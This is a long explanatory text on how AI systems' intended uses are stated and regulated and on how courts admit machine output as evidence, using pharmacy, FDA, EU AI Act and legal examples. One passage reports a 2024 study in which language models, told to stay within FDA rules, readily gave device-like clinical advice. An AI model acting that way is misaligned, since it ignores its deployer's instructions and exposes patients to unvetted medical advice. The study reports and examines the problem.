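Before the pharmacy chain can set one λ for its dispensing machines and another for its chatbot, it has to decide what each system is for. A developer or deployer records this decision in an *intended-use statement*, which describes the purposes, users and conditions a system is fit for, and usually names some uses it isn't fit for. Makers of drugs and medical devices wrote such statements long before AI developers did.

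In machine learning, the practice began with the *model card*, a short document that a developer publishes alongside a model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). The intended-use section of a card covers the main uses, the main users, and out-of-scope uses that people might be tempted to try. One of their examples warns against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (fragments of text). According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposed card has nine sections, and the developer reports performance in a different section from intended use. Mitchell and colleagues wanted readers to interpret the statistics in light of the intended uses. But a developer can easily fill in both sections without giving the error rate for any particular use.

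A template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still has the same three parts, and also asks developers to suggest better models for the uses they exclude. Developers often fill in these parts vaguely. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) counts 87 out-of-scope statements in the documentation of open-source models. Some developers exclude a use because they didn't build the model for it, and others because they think the stakes are too high, as in safety-critical systems. The card for Falcon-180B, a large language model, excludes "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". Deployers still have the hard task of working out what "adequate" means.

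### What one laboratory rules out

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific than most model cards. The current version, which the document-tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, bans customers from using Anthropic's models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, including whom to investigate, arrest or sentence. The ban has no exception for systems that are accurate enough, though Anthropic may agree to different limits with some government customers.

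Anthropic attaches conditions to eleven other areas: legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits, and rulings on civil cases or immigration status. If a customer uses a model to advise or decide about an individual in one of these areas, a qualified person must first review the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The individual must also learn that AI produced the recommendation. Anthropic has separate conditions for hardware that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to stop the hardware at any time, and a controller that doesn't depend on the model must enforce limits, such as those on dose.

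These rules apply differently to the student, the pharmacist and the dispensing machine. The student is asking for general information about drugs, which Anthropic exempts. The pharmacist may use the answer to advise a patient if she reviews it and tells the patient that she used AI. Using the model in the dispensing machine breaks the rules because the machine releases drugs based on the model's output without any review.

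Anthropic also treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals differently. An insurer may let a model approve doctor-ordered treatment without human review, but a person has to review a refusal. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without the treatment. This is a sensible judgment about penalty ratios, but Anthropic doesn't put numbers on it.

The policy contains no error rates for any of the eleven areas, and it requires the same review for a tax return as for a cancer diagnosis. Human review takes the place of a reliability figure, and how much protection it gives depends on the reviewer. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, 1% of the final decisions are wrong when the reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten, and 5% are wrong when she catches half. Anthropic requires the review to be "meaningful", but a deployer would have to measure how many mistakes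 its reviewer catches to know how much protection it has.

Anthropic now applies the conditions to anyone who uses its products for a high-risk recommendation. In an earlier update, it applied them only when a model's output went to consumers, and it exempted dealings between businesses.

### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed something closer to a method. It is for companies that use an AI model to produce evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) recommends seven steps:

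1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the *context of use*, meaning the model's role in answering the question and the other evidence considered with it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

The FDA published this as a draft in January 2025 and doesn't appear to have finalized it. The agency's list, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still gives the January 2025 document. The newer entry above it, the FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026), is a separate publication. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the agency's drug center plans more guidance on AI, including a supplement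 on software assurance in manufacturing and clinical studies.

Risk in the third step has two parts. *Model influence* is how much weight the model's output carries relative to the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The FDA wants companies to rate the two independently, and to rate the consequence as if they didn't know how the model would be used.

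One of the FDA's two examples concerns a hypothetical drug, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Some turned out to be at low risk, so the company now wants to use a model to choose who can go home. The question (step 1) is which participants are at low risk and don't need monitoring in hospital. In the context of use (step 2), the model predicts each participant's risk from lab values and baseline characteristics, and that prediction alone determines who goes home. Model influence is therefore high (step 3), and so is the consequence of a wrong decision, because a participant at home may have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly. Together they make the model risk high, so the FDA would expect stricter performance criteria and might ask for more documentation.

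The FDA doesn't quantify "stricter". Suppose wrongly sending someone home is 999 times as bad as correctly sending someone home is good. The threshold is then 99.9%. By the arithmetic of error-free trials, the company would need about 3,000 participants whom the model rated low-risk, none of whom had a reaction, to show that the model meets it. Early drug trials rarely have that many people.

At step 7, a company that falls short of the required standard can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, add safeguards, try a different kind of model, or revise or give up the use. Adding evidence makes the decision depend less on the model, which is why the pharmacist could tolerate a less accurate system once she had checked a reference work.

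It can be hard to tell how much other evidence adds to a model's output. In the FDA's second example, a camera system checks how full every vial of Drug B is, and the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch by hand. The FDA rates the consequence of an error as high but the model's influence as low because of the hand measurements, so it rates the risk as medium. That rating seems right for a fault that affects a whole batch but too low for scattered faults. If 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled, a sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them, so the camera is almost the only protection against such faults.

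The draft is strongest on how to measure performance. The FDA asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate. If a person works with the model, it asks the company to test the two together, not just the model. Anthropic's customers would have to do the same to learn how much their human review helps.

### Categories for medical software

Medical regulators use a similar grid for software that is itself a medical device. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published it in 2014. The grid categorizes software by how its information will be used and how serious the patient's condition is, with category IV having the greatest potential impact.

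| Condition | To treat or diagnose | To drive clinical management | To inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

"Driving" management means guiding the next step, for example by helping a clinician use a medicine safely. "Informing" management means supplying background or options. For patients in a critical condition, the pharmacist's screen would probably be in category III and the dispensing machine in category IV.

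The rows correspond roughly to the FDA's decision consequence and the columns to model influence. Model influence depends on what other evidence a particular company collects, whereas a manufacturer can state the purpose of its software before anyone buys it. That makes the grid easier to apply to a product, but the category can become out of date. If a pharmacy connects the software behind the pharmacist's screen to a machine that releases drugs, the software should move up a category even though its code hasn't changed. The Forum also puts software with several uses in the highest category that any of them would have, so a general-purpose chatbot sold for all medical purposes would be in category IV.

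### How the EU sorts uses

Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a system's classification also depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that this is the use the provider (the company that supplies the system) describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A system can be "high-risk" in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under the product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Medical software usually comes under the product laws. *K-anonymity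 decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* notes that clinical decision-support software that qualifies as a medical device is high-risk by that route.

A system with a purpose in Annex III can avoid the high-risk label if it doesn't materially influence decisions. The exception covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, checks for departures from earlier decisions, and preparatory tasks. A program that files job applications by date would probably qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not. This test resembles the FDA's concept of model influence but has only two levels.

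Having a person in the loop isn't enough to qualify for the exception. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the Commission's draft, high-risk systems must have human oversight, and having it doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. Freshfields, another law firm, says the kind of human involvement can still help a provider argue that its system only does preparatory work. A provider that relies on the exception must still register the system, though the 2026 amendments reduced the information it must supply, according to the law firm Steptoe.

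Of these schemes, the Act comes closest to requiring an error rate. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, obliges the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that include the level of accuracy they can expect, how the provider measured it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for the particular groups the system is meant for. A pharmacy chain might learn from them that its system is wrong far more often about children than about adults. However, the Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, so the chain would still have to compare the figure with its own threshold.

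No deployer can demand this information under the Act yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until someone changes their design significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

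### A permission that widens in Utah

Utah is trying a different approach with an AI from Nolla Health that can issue a first prescription for acne without an office visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported the approval on 5 October. The permission is very narrow at first. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats only adults, doesn't cover severe acne, and can prescribe only approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. This rules out isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

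Supervision then loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

If physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate would probably be below 3%. If they found none in the first 500, it would probably be below 0.6%. Such results are unlikely, since Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians might disagree with as many as 4 of the first 100 prescriptions and 20 of the first 500. Even if every disagreement is an error, 96% accuracy is enough for any penalty ratio up to 24.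 That is probably sufficient for an acne cream, since a poor choice usually results in irritated skin or a few wasted weeks. An accuracy of 96% would be far too low for a machine that releases dangerous drug combinations.

The published stages advance according to the number of patients, regardless of the results. A stronger design would also set an error rate above which physicians resume approving every prescription. The weekly sample needs to be fairly large, because detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% takes about 180 reviewed cases.

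Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has longer stages. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Both pilots may also face a legal problem. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules for such programs but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla Health's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

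### Whether statements confine use

Nolla Health's software can't issue a prescription outside its list. Most intended-use statements have no such mechanism to enforce them, and the evidence that they limit use is poor. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that the public increasingly uses general-purpose chatbots for clinical decisions, despite statements that people shouldn't. *K-anonymity decay* reports that 72% of physicians said they used AI in their practice in 2026, with much of that use on consumer tools rather than validated medical devices. Police have also made arrests based on face-recognition matches labelled as leads only.

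None of this shows how people would behave without the statements, which may deter some hospitals and companies even if they don't deter patients. But the models themselves do little to keep people within the stated uses. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested two popular language models, neither of which the FDA had authorized to support clinical decisions. They instructed the models to stay within the FDA's rules for software that isn't a medical device, but the models readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios. Although newer models may follow such instructions better, this test was easier than ordinary use, where the terms of service are usually on a web page and not in the prompt.

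Disclaimers could at least remind users of the limits as they read an answer, but they have almost disappeared. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. They also became rarer in answers about medical images. The table shows how common they were for each kind of question, across all the years and models.

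| Kind of question | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| Symptoms and treatment | 14.1% |
| Mental health | 12.6% |
| Test results | 5.2% |
| Emergencies | 4.8% |
| Drug safety and interactions | 2.5% |

The fall isn't necessarily a loss, since a disclaimer on every answer wouldn't help readers decide which answers to doubt. The pattern in the table is more troubling, because the models don't seem to have added disclaimers based on the stakes. They gave disclaimers about a third as often in emergencies as for questions about symptoms, and least often for drug interactions, where a mistake can kill.

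A developer can partly enforce its terms. Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and can suspend those who break its policy. But it mostly sees the messages that pass through its systems, and the review it requires happens elsewhere. If a clinic promises that a doctor checks every answer, the messages may look the same whether the doctor reads the answers or approves them unread. A written statement may therefore mainly settle who is responsible after something goes wrong, so a limit that must always hold should be built into the software.

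### Whether a general-purpose model can list its uses

When asked for better statements of what a system is fit for, developers can reasonably reply that nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. They have made this point in Europe, where BSA, a trade association of software companies, argued in a submission that a system's intended purpose should decide whether it is high-risk, and that treating all multi-use AI as inherently high-risk would create needless burdens.

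The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, take a harder line. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially when they are foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't help a provider whose advertising promoted the same use. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups feared this would make general-purpose AI high-risk. BSA (2026) objected in September that the draft makes such a system high-risk unless its provider prevents every possible high-risk use downstream. That seems to overstate the Commission's general principles, which call for clear limits, stated consistently in all of a provider's materials, but don't require the provider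 to make misuse impossible. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version.

The developers are right about individual uses, but their argument is less convincing for classes of use. Anthropic has sorted high-risk recommendations into eleven areas without listing every question a customer might ask. A developer could test its model on a sample of tasks from each area and publish the error rates, much as Artificial Analysis already does for factual questions in law and health. Those rates wouldn't carry over exactly to any one hospital or bank, because each has its own mix of cases, but they would give a deployer a much better starting point than a list of areas with no figures.

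Whoever picks the use has to do the rest of the work. The AI Act reflects this, since a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's obligations. But as Steptoe describes the amended rules, the original provider's obligation in such cases doesn't apply if it expressly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. That gives developers a reason to formally exclude high-risk uses, and a deployer that goes ahead anyway may then get less help from the company that knows the model best.

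The pharmacy chain could write a useful statement from the answers it has already marked. For answers above the 90% cut-off, the system's true error rate is probably below 2.1% for adults, within the chain's 5% budget, but could be as high as 22% for children. The chain could therefore declare the system fit to release drugs for adults but require a pharmacist's approval for every child. It could also require approval for every transplant patient, because it has marked too few of their cases to know the error rate. The statement should include the model version and prompt the chain tested, so that pharmacists can see when it no longer applies.

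## How courts decide whether machine output may be used as evidence

A court can be stricter than an intended-use statement, which depends mostly on the good faith of the people who write and read it. A judge can keep a machine's output out of a trial until the side offering it shows that it is reliable. *Admissibility* is whether the court may consider a piece of evidence at all. If the evidence is admitted, the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides its *weight*, which is how much it counts.

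The test for expert evidence in US federal courts comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to examine the method behind an expert's opinion, and suggested asking:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other specialists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
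- how often it is wrong, and what standards control its use
- whether specialists generally accept it

These factors are suggestions, so a method can fail one and still be admitted. Many courts had previously asked only whether a method was generally accepted, and some states, including New York, still do. In 1999 the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to experts who aren't scientists, such as accountants.

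Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four conditions for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury (a), the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data (b), it must come from reliable principles and methods (c), and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case (d). Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that each condition is "more likely than not" met. That standard already applied, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these conditions to the jury as questions of weight.

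### An AI accounting report

Suppose a furniture company sues its former bookkeeper for approving fake invoices. An AI program reads 12,000 invoices and marks 227 of them, totaling $400,000, as fake. The company's accountant wants to testify that the company lost that amount.

**(a) The output must help the jury.** Jurors can't compare 12,000 invoices themselves, so a program's list of suspicious ones would help them. If the output also included a finding that the bookkeeper meant to steal, the judge would probably exclude that finding, because jurors can judge intent from the same facts.

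**(b) Data.** The accountant has to know what went into the program. If the company gave it only the invoices that the bookkeeper approved, nobody can tell whether her invoices look worse than anyone else's.

**(c) Method.** The developer tested the program on 10,000 invoices, including 500 known fakes. It marked 450 of the fakes and 95 genuine invoices as fake, so 83% of the invoices it marked were fake. If outsiders have repeated the test and forensic accountants use the program, the method probably passes.

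**(d) Application.** In the test, 5% of the invoices were fake. If only 1% of the company's invoices are fake, there are 120 fakes, and a program with the same error rates would catch 108 of them and wrongly mark 119 genuine invoices. Those add up to the 227 in the report, but fewer than half would be fake. The 83% would therefore not apply to this company, even though the program was working as well as it did in the test.

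The accountant can estimate how many of the marked invoices are fake by checking a random sample against delivery records. If 29 of 60 are fake, the judge could admit the report as a list of invoices for a person to check, but should not admit it as evidence that the loss was $400,000. A witness who knows only that the program is "83% accurate" would miss this problem.

### One gate and several standards of proof

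Rule 702 has the same wording for the furniture company's claim and for a murder trial, and the judge applies the same standard in both. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), a drug case, the Supreme Court held that the side offering evidence must show that the facts making it admissible are more likely than not true, whatever that side has to prove to win the case. The stakes matter later, when the court applies the *standard of proof*, which is how sure it must be before it decides against someone.

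The law professor John Kaplan derived that standard from the costs of error in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Let I be the harm of convicting an innocent person, G the harm of acquitting a guilty one, and P the probability of guilt. Convicting does an average harm of (1 − P)I, and acquitting does an average harm of PG. Convicting is therefore the less harmful choice when

P > I/(I + G).

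This is the threshold λ/(1+λ) again, with λ equal to I/G.

| Standard of proof | Example | Ratio of harms | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil claims | 1 | 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending a parent's rights | 3 | 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Crimes | 10 | 91% |

The 10 comes from the 18th-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The 3 is only an illustration, and US courts generally refuse to put numbers on the two higher standards.

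In this formula, the threshold depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two possible errors, not on their size. Wrongly taking $5,000 from a defendant is about as bad as wrongly denying a claimant $5,000, and the same is true of $5 million, so both claims get the 50% threshold. Wrongly convicting someone of murder is far worse than wrongly convicting someone of shoplifting, but freeing a murderer is also far worse than freeing a shoplifter. That gives some support to using one standard for all crimes, though it would be a coincidence if the two harms rose in exact proportion.

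The main objection is that a high probability doesn't always seem to be enough. In an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1977), 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. The other 501 climbed the fence, and nobody kept records of who paid. The organizer can show a 50.1% chance that any given spectator didn't pay. If the civil standard required only a probability above 50%, the organizer could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid. Most people think he should win against none of them, because he has no evidence about any particular spectator.

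Defenders of Kaplan's approach can reply that letting the organizer win would do further harm, such as removing his reason to keep records. That only partly explains why the verdict would seem unfair to the spectator who paid. The same objection applies to some AI output. If a program reports that 95% of employees with a certain profile commit fraud, that figure is still evidence about the profile, even if it is perfectly calibrated. The accounting report is better in this respect because it identifies particular invoices, which the bookkeeper can explain one by one.

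Courts can admit evidence easily and then require a high standard of proof, if jurors know how doubtful the evidence is. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that a program works. If it works, it is right in 98% of cases like this one, and otherwise it is right half the time. If the other evidence is evenly balanced, the program's output is right with probability 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 79%. That is enough for the furniture company to win, but a prosecutor would need further evidence that multiplied the odds of guilt by about 2.7 to reach 91%. If jurors instead assume that whatever a judge admits must work, they will treat the 79% as 98% and convict.

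Courts may apply the test for admitting expert evidence less strictly in criminal trials than in civil ones, even though its wording is the same. In *Navigating Expert Reliability*, Risinger (2000) reviewed published decisions and found that civil defendants usually won their challenges to the other side's experts, while criminal defendants nearly always lost theirs. His review is old and covers only published rulings.

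### What judges have asked about AI output

The papers for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describe two recent rulings on experts who relied on software they couldn't explain. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a trust in New York, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of damages. The expert couldn't tell the judge what he had typed, what sources Copilot had used or how it reached its answer. The court then entered one question into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time.

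The answers ranged only from about $948,000 to $951,000, so their variation is weaker evidence of unreliability than the missing prompt. Without the prompt, the other side couldn't tell whether the expert had asked the right question.

*Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a patent case in Delaware, involved two tools that scored how valuable patents were. The damages expert couldn't explain how the first one calculated its score. He understood the second, but he had no reason for giving equal weight to all its inputs, which included the number of inventors named on a patent. The judge excluded his testimony. An expert who understands a tool must therefore also be able to connect its output to the question in the case, as condition (d) requires.

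Courts have a weaker test when no expert testifies. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item (show that it is what the party claims) with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item authentic, not whether it probably is.

In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman named Karen suspected that someone was taking her mail. She tested an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, by mailing it to her brother, and it arrived. Then she mailed one to herself and tracked it to Gafford's home. Gafford argued that she couldn't explain how the device worked, but the appeals court found her evidence sufficient. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, said the evidence passed only because the standard was so low.

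He is right about the trial run, since one success rules out only error rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. But the result was still persuasive, because a faulty tracker would be unlikely to pick out the home of the accused by chance. When an AI program names a suspect, the jury may have no such independent check.

By contrast, the judge in *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case in New York, refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages without more evidence, such as testimony from someone with personal knowledge. European police had intercepted the messages, and the defense argued that the police had probably used AI to produce the spreadsheets. Prosecutors had a certificate stating that the files came from a storage device, but they did not plan to call anyone who could explain the decryption. The judge found that the certificate did not show where the messages came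 from or whether the spreadsheets reproduced them accurately.

The two rulings are hard to fit under one standard. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* finds the same inconsistency in 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. Several judges demanded proof of reliability because the rule says "accurate result", though authentication is supposed to require much less. The judges found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 cases. Only two of the parties offering evidence had relied on the rule.

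Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to abolish Rule 901(b)(9) because it confuses authenticity with reliability. Capra agrees that it does, but he worries about losing an easy way to authenticate readings from scales and blood pressure machines. That worry seems less serious given that nearly all the cases in the study involved phones, computers and similar devices. But judges seldom write opinions about simple instruments like scales, so a study of opinions would miss most of the rule's ordinary uses.

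### Proposed Rule 707

If the furniture company sent its office manager instead of its accountant to court with the AI report, Rule 702 might not apply, because she wouldn't be offering an expert opinion. The committee tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025.

The proposal covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers "without an expert witness" and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)". The proposal exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments". Under this rule, the office manager's printout would have had to meet the same four conditions as the accountant's testimony.

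The committee received more than 70 written comments. Some groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told it that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. An officer who only "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program, as the committee put it, can't explain the program's match to a jury.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, pointed out that any computer printout is machine-generated. AAJ (2026), an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, doubted that judges would apply the rule only where the committee intended. It also noted that a mercury thermometer, which the committee gave as an example of an exempt instrument, generates nothing by machine. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence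 Challenges the Federal Rules*, AAJ also worried about evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. Others warned that only wealthy parties could afford the technical experts.

Two objections concerned the rule itself rather than its wording. The Justice Department, which cast the only vote against publishing the rule, argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative problem. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called the rule redundant. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, since parties might take a rule for admitting AI output without an expert as encouragement to offer it that way.

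The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply seems right, because a party that can get its evidence admitted under Rule 901(b)(9) gains nothing from a stricter test. It also weakens the claim of redundancy. Rule 702 clearly covers the accountant, but in Gafford an appeals court accepted a device's output from someone who couldn't explain it. The objection about breadth is stronger, though better drafting could address much of it.

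The committee revised the proposal in May 2026. The new version covers "a product of artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof. The note to the proposal suggests validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. Under the note, judges should also consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators can access it.

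The revised definition of artificial intelligence is still too broad. It includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a phone that estimates when a driver will arrive seems to qualify.

Under the note, a judge should usually exclude the output of a program that nobody can explain, but may admit it if the system has a proven low error rate. When a judge objected in January that this would be troubling if someone's liberty were at stake, Capra compared the program to a police dog. Nobody knows how a dog reaches its conclusion, but a court can admit the result if the dog has been properly trained and has been right in 800 situations.

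The usual statistical estimate from 800 successes without an error puts the dog's error rate below about 0.4% on similar searches. That is better evidence than a fluent explanation with no test results behind it. But an explanation is more useful to a defendant, because it may show why this case differs from the others. If the dog trained on suitcases and the police used it on a crowded train, its 800 successes with suitcases are weak evidence that it was right on the train.

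The committee chose to consult technical experts first rather than publish the revised version for another round of comments. The Standing Committee, its parent body, took no further action in June. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked the organizers of the October symposium to consider how an opponent can test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if officials revive it, the rule can't take effect before December 2029.

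Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. As Solum (2026) summarizes his argument in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the testimony would be hearsay, which courts generally exclude unless an exception applies. Under Bellin's proposal, courts would treat the ChatGPT testimony the same way and use the exceptions to separate good evidence from bad.

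The committee thought the hearsay rule unsuitable because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. This reason isn't decisive, because many hearsay exceptions cover cases where nobody can question the speaker. A bigger problem with applying the rule to programs is that some of those exceptions depend on human psychology. For example, courts trust a startled cry because the speaker had no time to invent a lie, but a program's speed offers no such assurance.

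### Validation for a stated range

Forensic laboratories have had to deal with condition (d) for longer than AI developers have. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (2016) asked whether each technique works in principle and whether the examiner applied it reliably in the case at hand. The council wanted courts to hear error rates from tests in which examiners compared samples whose true source the researchers knew.

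The council found two suitable studies of fingerprint comparison. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 comparisons in one study and in 42 of 995 in the other. The council reported the 95% upper bounds on these error rates, 1 in 306 and 1 in 18, the same kind of bound that the pharmacy chain used for its cut-offs. The gap between them is a good reason not to quote a single error rate for fingerprints, since the rate probably depends on the quality of the prints, the examiners and the design of the test.

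Some programs interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. The council considered the leading ones reliable for mixtures of up to three people, provided the sample was large enough and the person of interest contributed at least 20% of the DNA. It wanted more evidence for other mixtures. A program might still be right about a person who contributed 5%, but the tests the council had seen didn't establish how often.

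Courts don't always treat such limits as binding. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, prosecutors used a program called STRmix to link a man to a gun through a three-person DNA mixture in which his share would have been about 7%. The trial judge excluded the result, but an appeals court reversed in 2021 after finding that STRmix satisfied the Daubert factors. The dispute was possible only because the council had published a range. When a developer reports just one accuracy figure, a defendant can't tell whether his case falls within the tested range.

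### England's opposite default

In the United States, the side offering an expert's evidence has to show that the method is reliable. English courts instead presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A 1984 law required prosecutors to prove that a computer was working, but the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticized this requirement as a burden with little benefit. Parliament then repealed it with effect from 2000, and courts returned to the older presumption.

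The Post Office scandal exposed the weakness of this default. Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, showed money missing at branch post offices, and UK courts convicted more than 900 branch managers of crimes such as theft and false accounting. Many of the shortfalls didn't exist. A High Court judge found in 2019 that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England in 2024.

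A system can work properly almost everywhere and still be unreliable in the cases that reach court. Suppose a company has 10,000 branches, and in one year managers steal money at 20 of them while software errors create false shortfalls at another 20. The accounts are correct at 99.8% of branches, but prosecutors look only at the 40 with a shortfall, where half the managers are innocent. A court that presumes the accounts are correct because computers usually work properly overlooks how these cases were selected.

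The default also puts the burden on the person least able to meet it. A branch manager could report that the figures looked wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had the error logs. But under the US approach, proving the reliability of every till receipt and text message would waste a lot of court time. A sensible compromise is to presume that routine records are accurate, but require proof when the output is the main evidence against someone, or when only the side relying on it can inspect the system.

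In January 2025, while the presumption was still in force, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it for criminal cases. It suggested that any change exclude routine material such as text messages and breathalyzer readings. This exclusion would require drawing much the same line that the US committee struggled to draw around "simple scientific instruments".

### What a deployer can borrow from the courts

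The pharmacy chain can ask the same questions about error rates and fit that a judge should ask. A manager who approved its system for a children's hospital because of its low overall error rate would repeat the accountant's mistake with the invoices.

A court case also gives someone a reason to look for faults in the machine's output. The bookkeeper's lawyer wants to find the genuine invoices among the 227, while the company and its software supplier would rather not. A patient at the pharmacy counter has no lawyer to look for errors before the machine releases the drugs. The pharmacy chain could give that job to pharmacists who don't report to the people running the system, let them see its logs, and reward them for each serious mistake they find. Otherwise the chain, like the Post Office, will hold the only records that could show its software was wrong.

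The "more likely than not" standard shouldn't carry over to the dispensing machine. A judge can admit a program that has a 60% chance of working because other evidence and a higher standard of proof come later, but the dispensing machine has no later stage. If the chain were only 60% sure that its system worked, and the system was right 98% of the time if it worked and 50% if it didn't, as before, the machine would release drugs on answers with a 79% chance of being right. That is acceptable only if the penalty ratio is below about 3.7.

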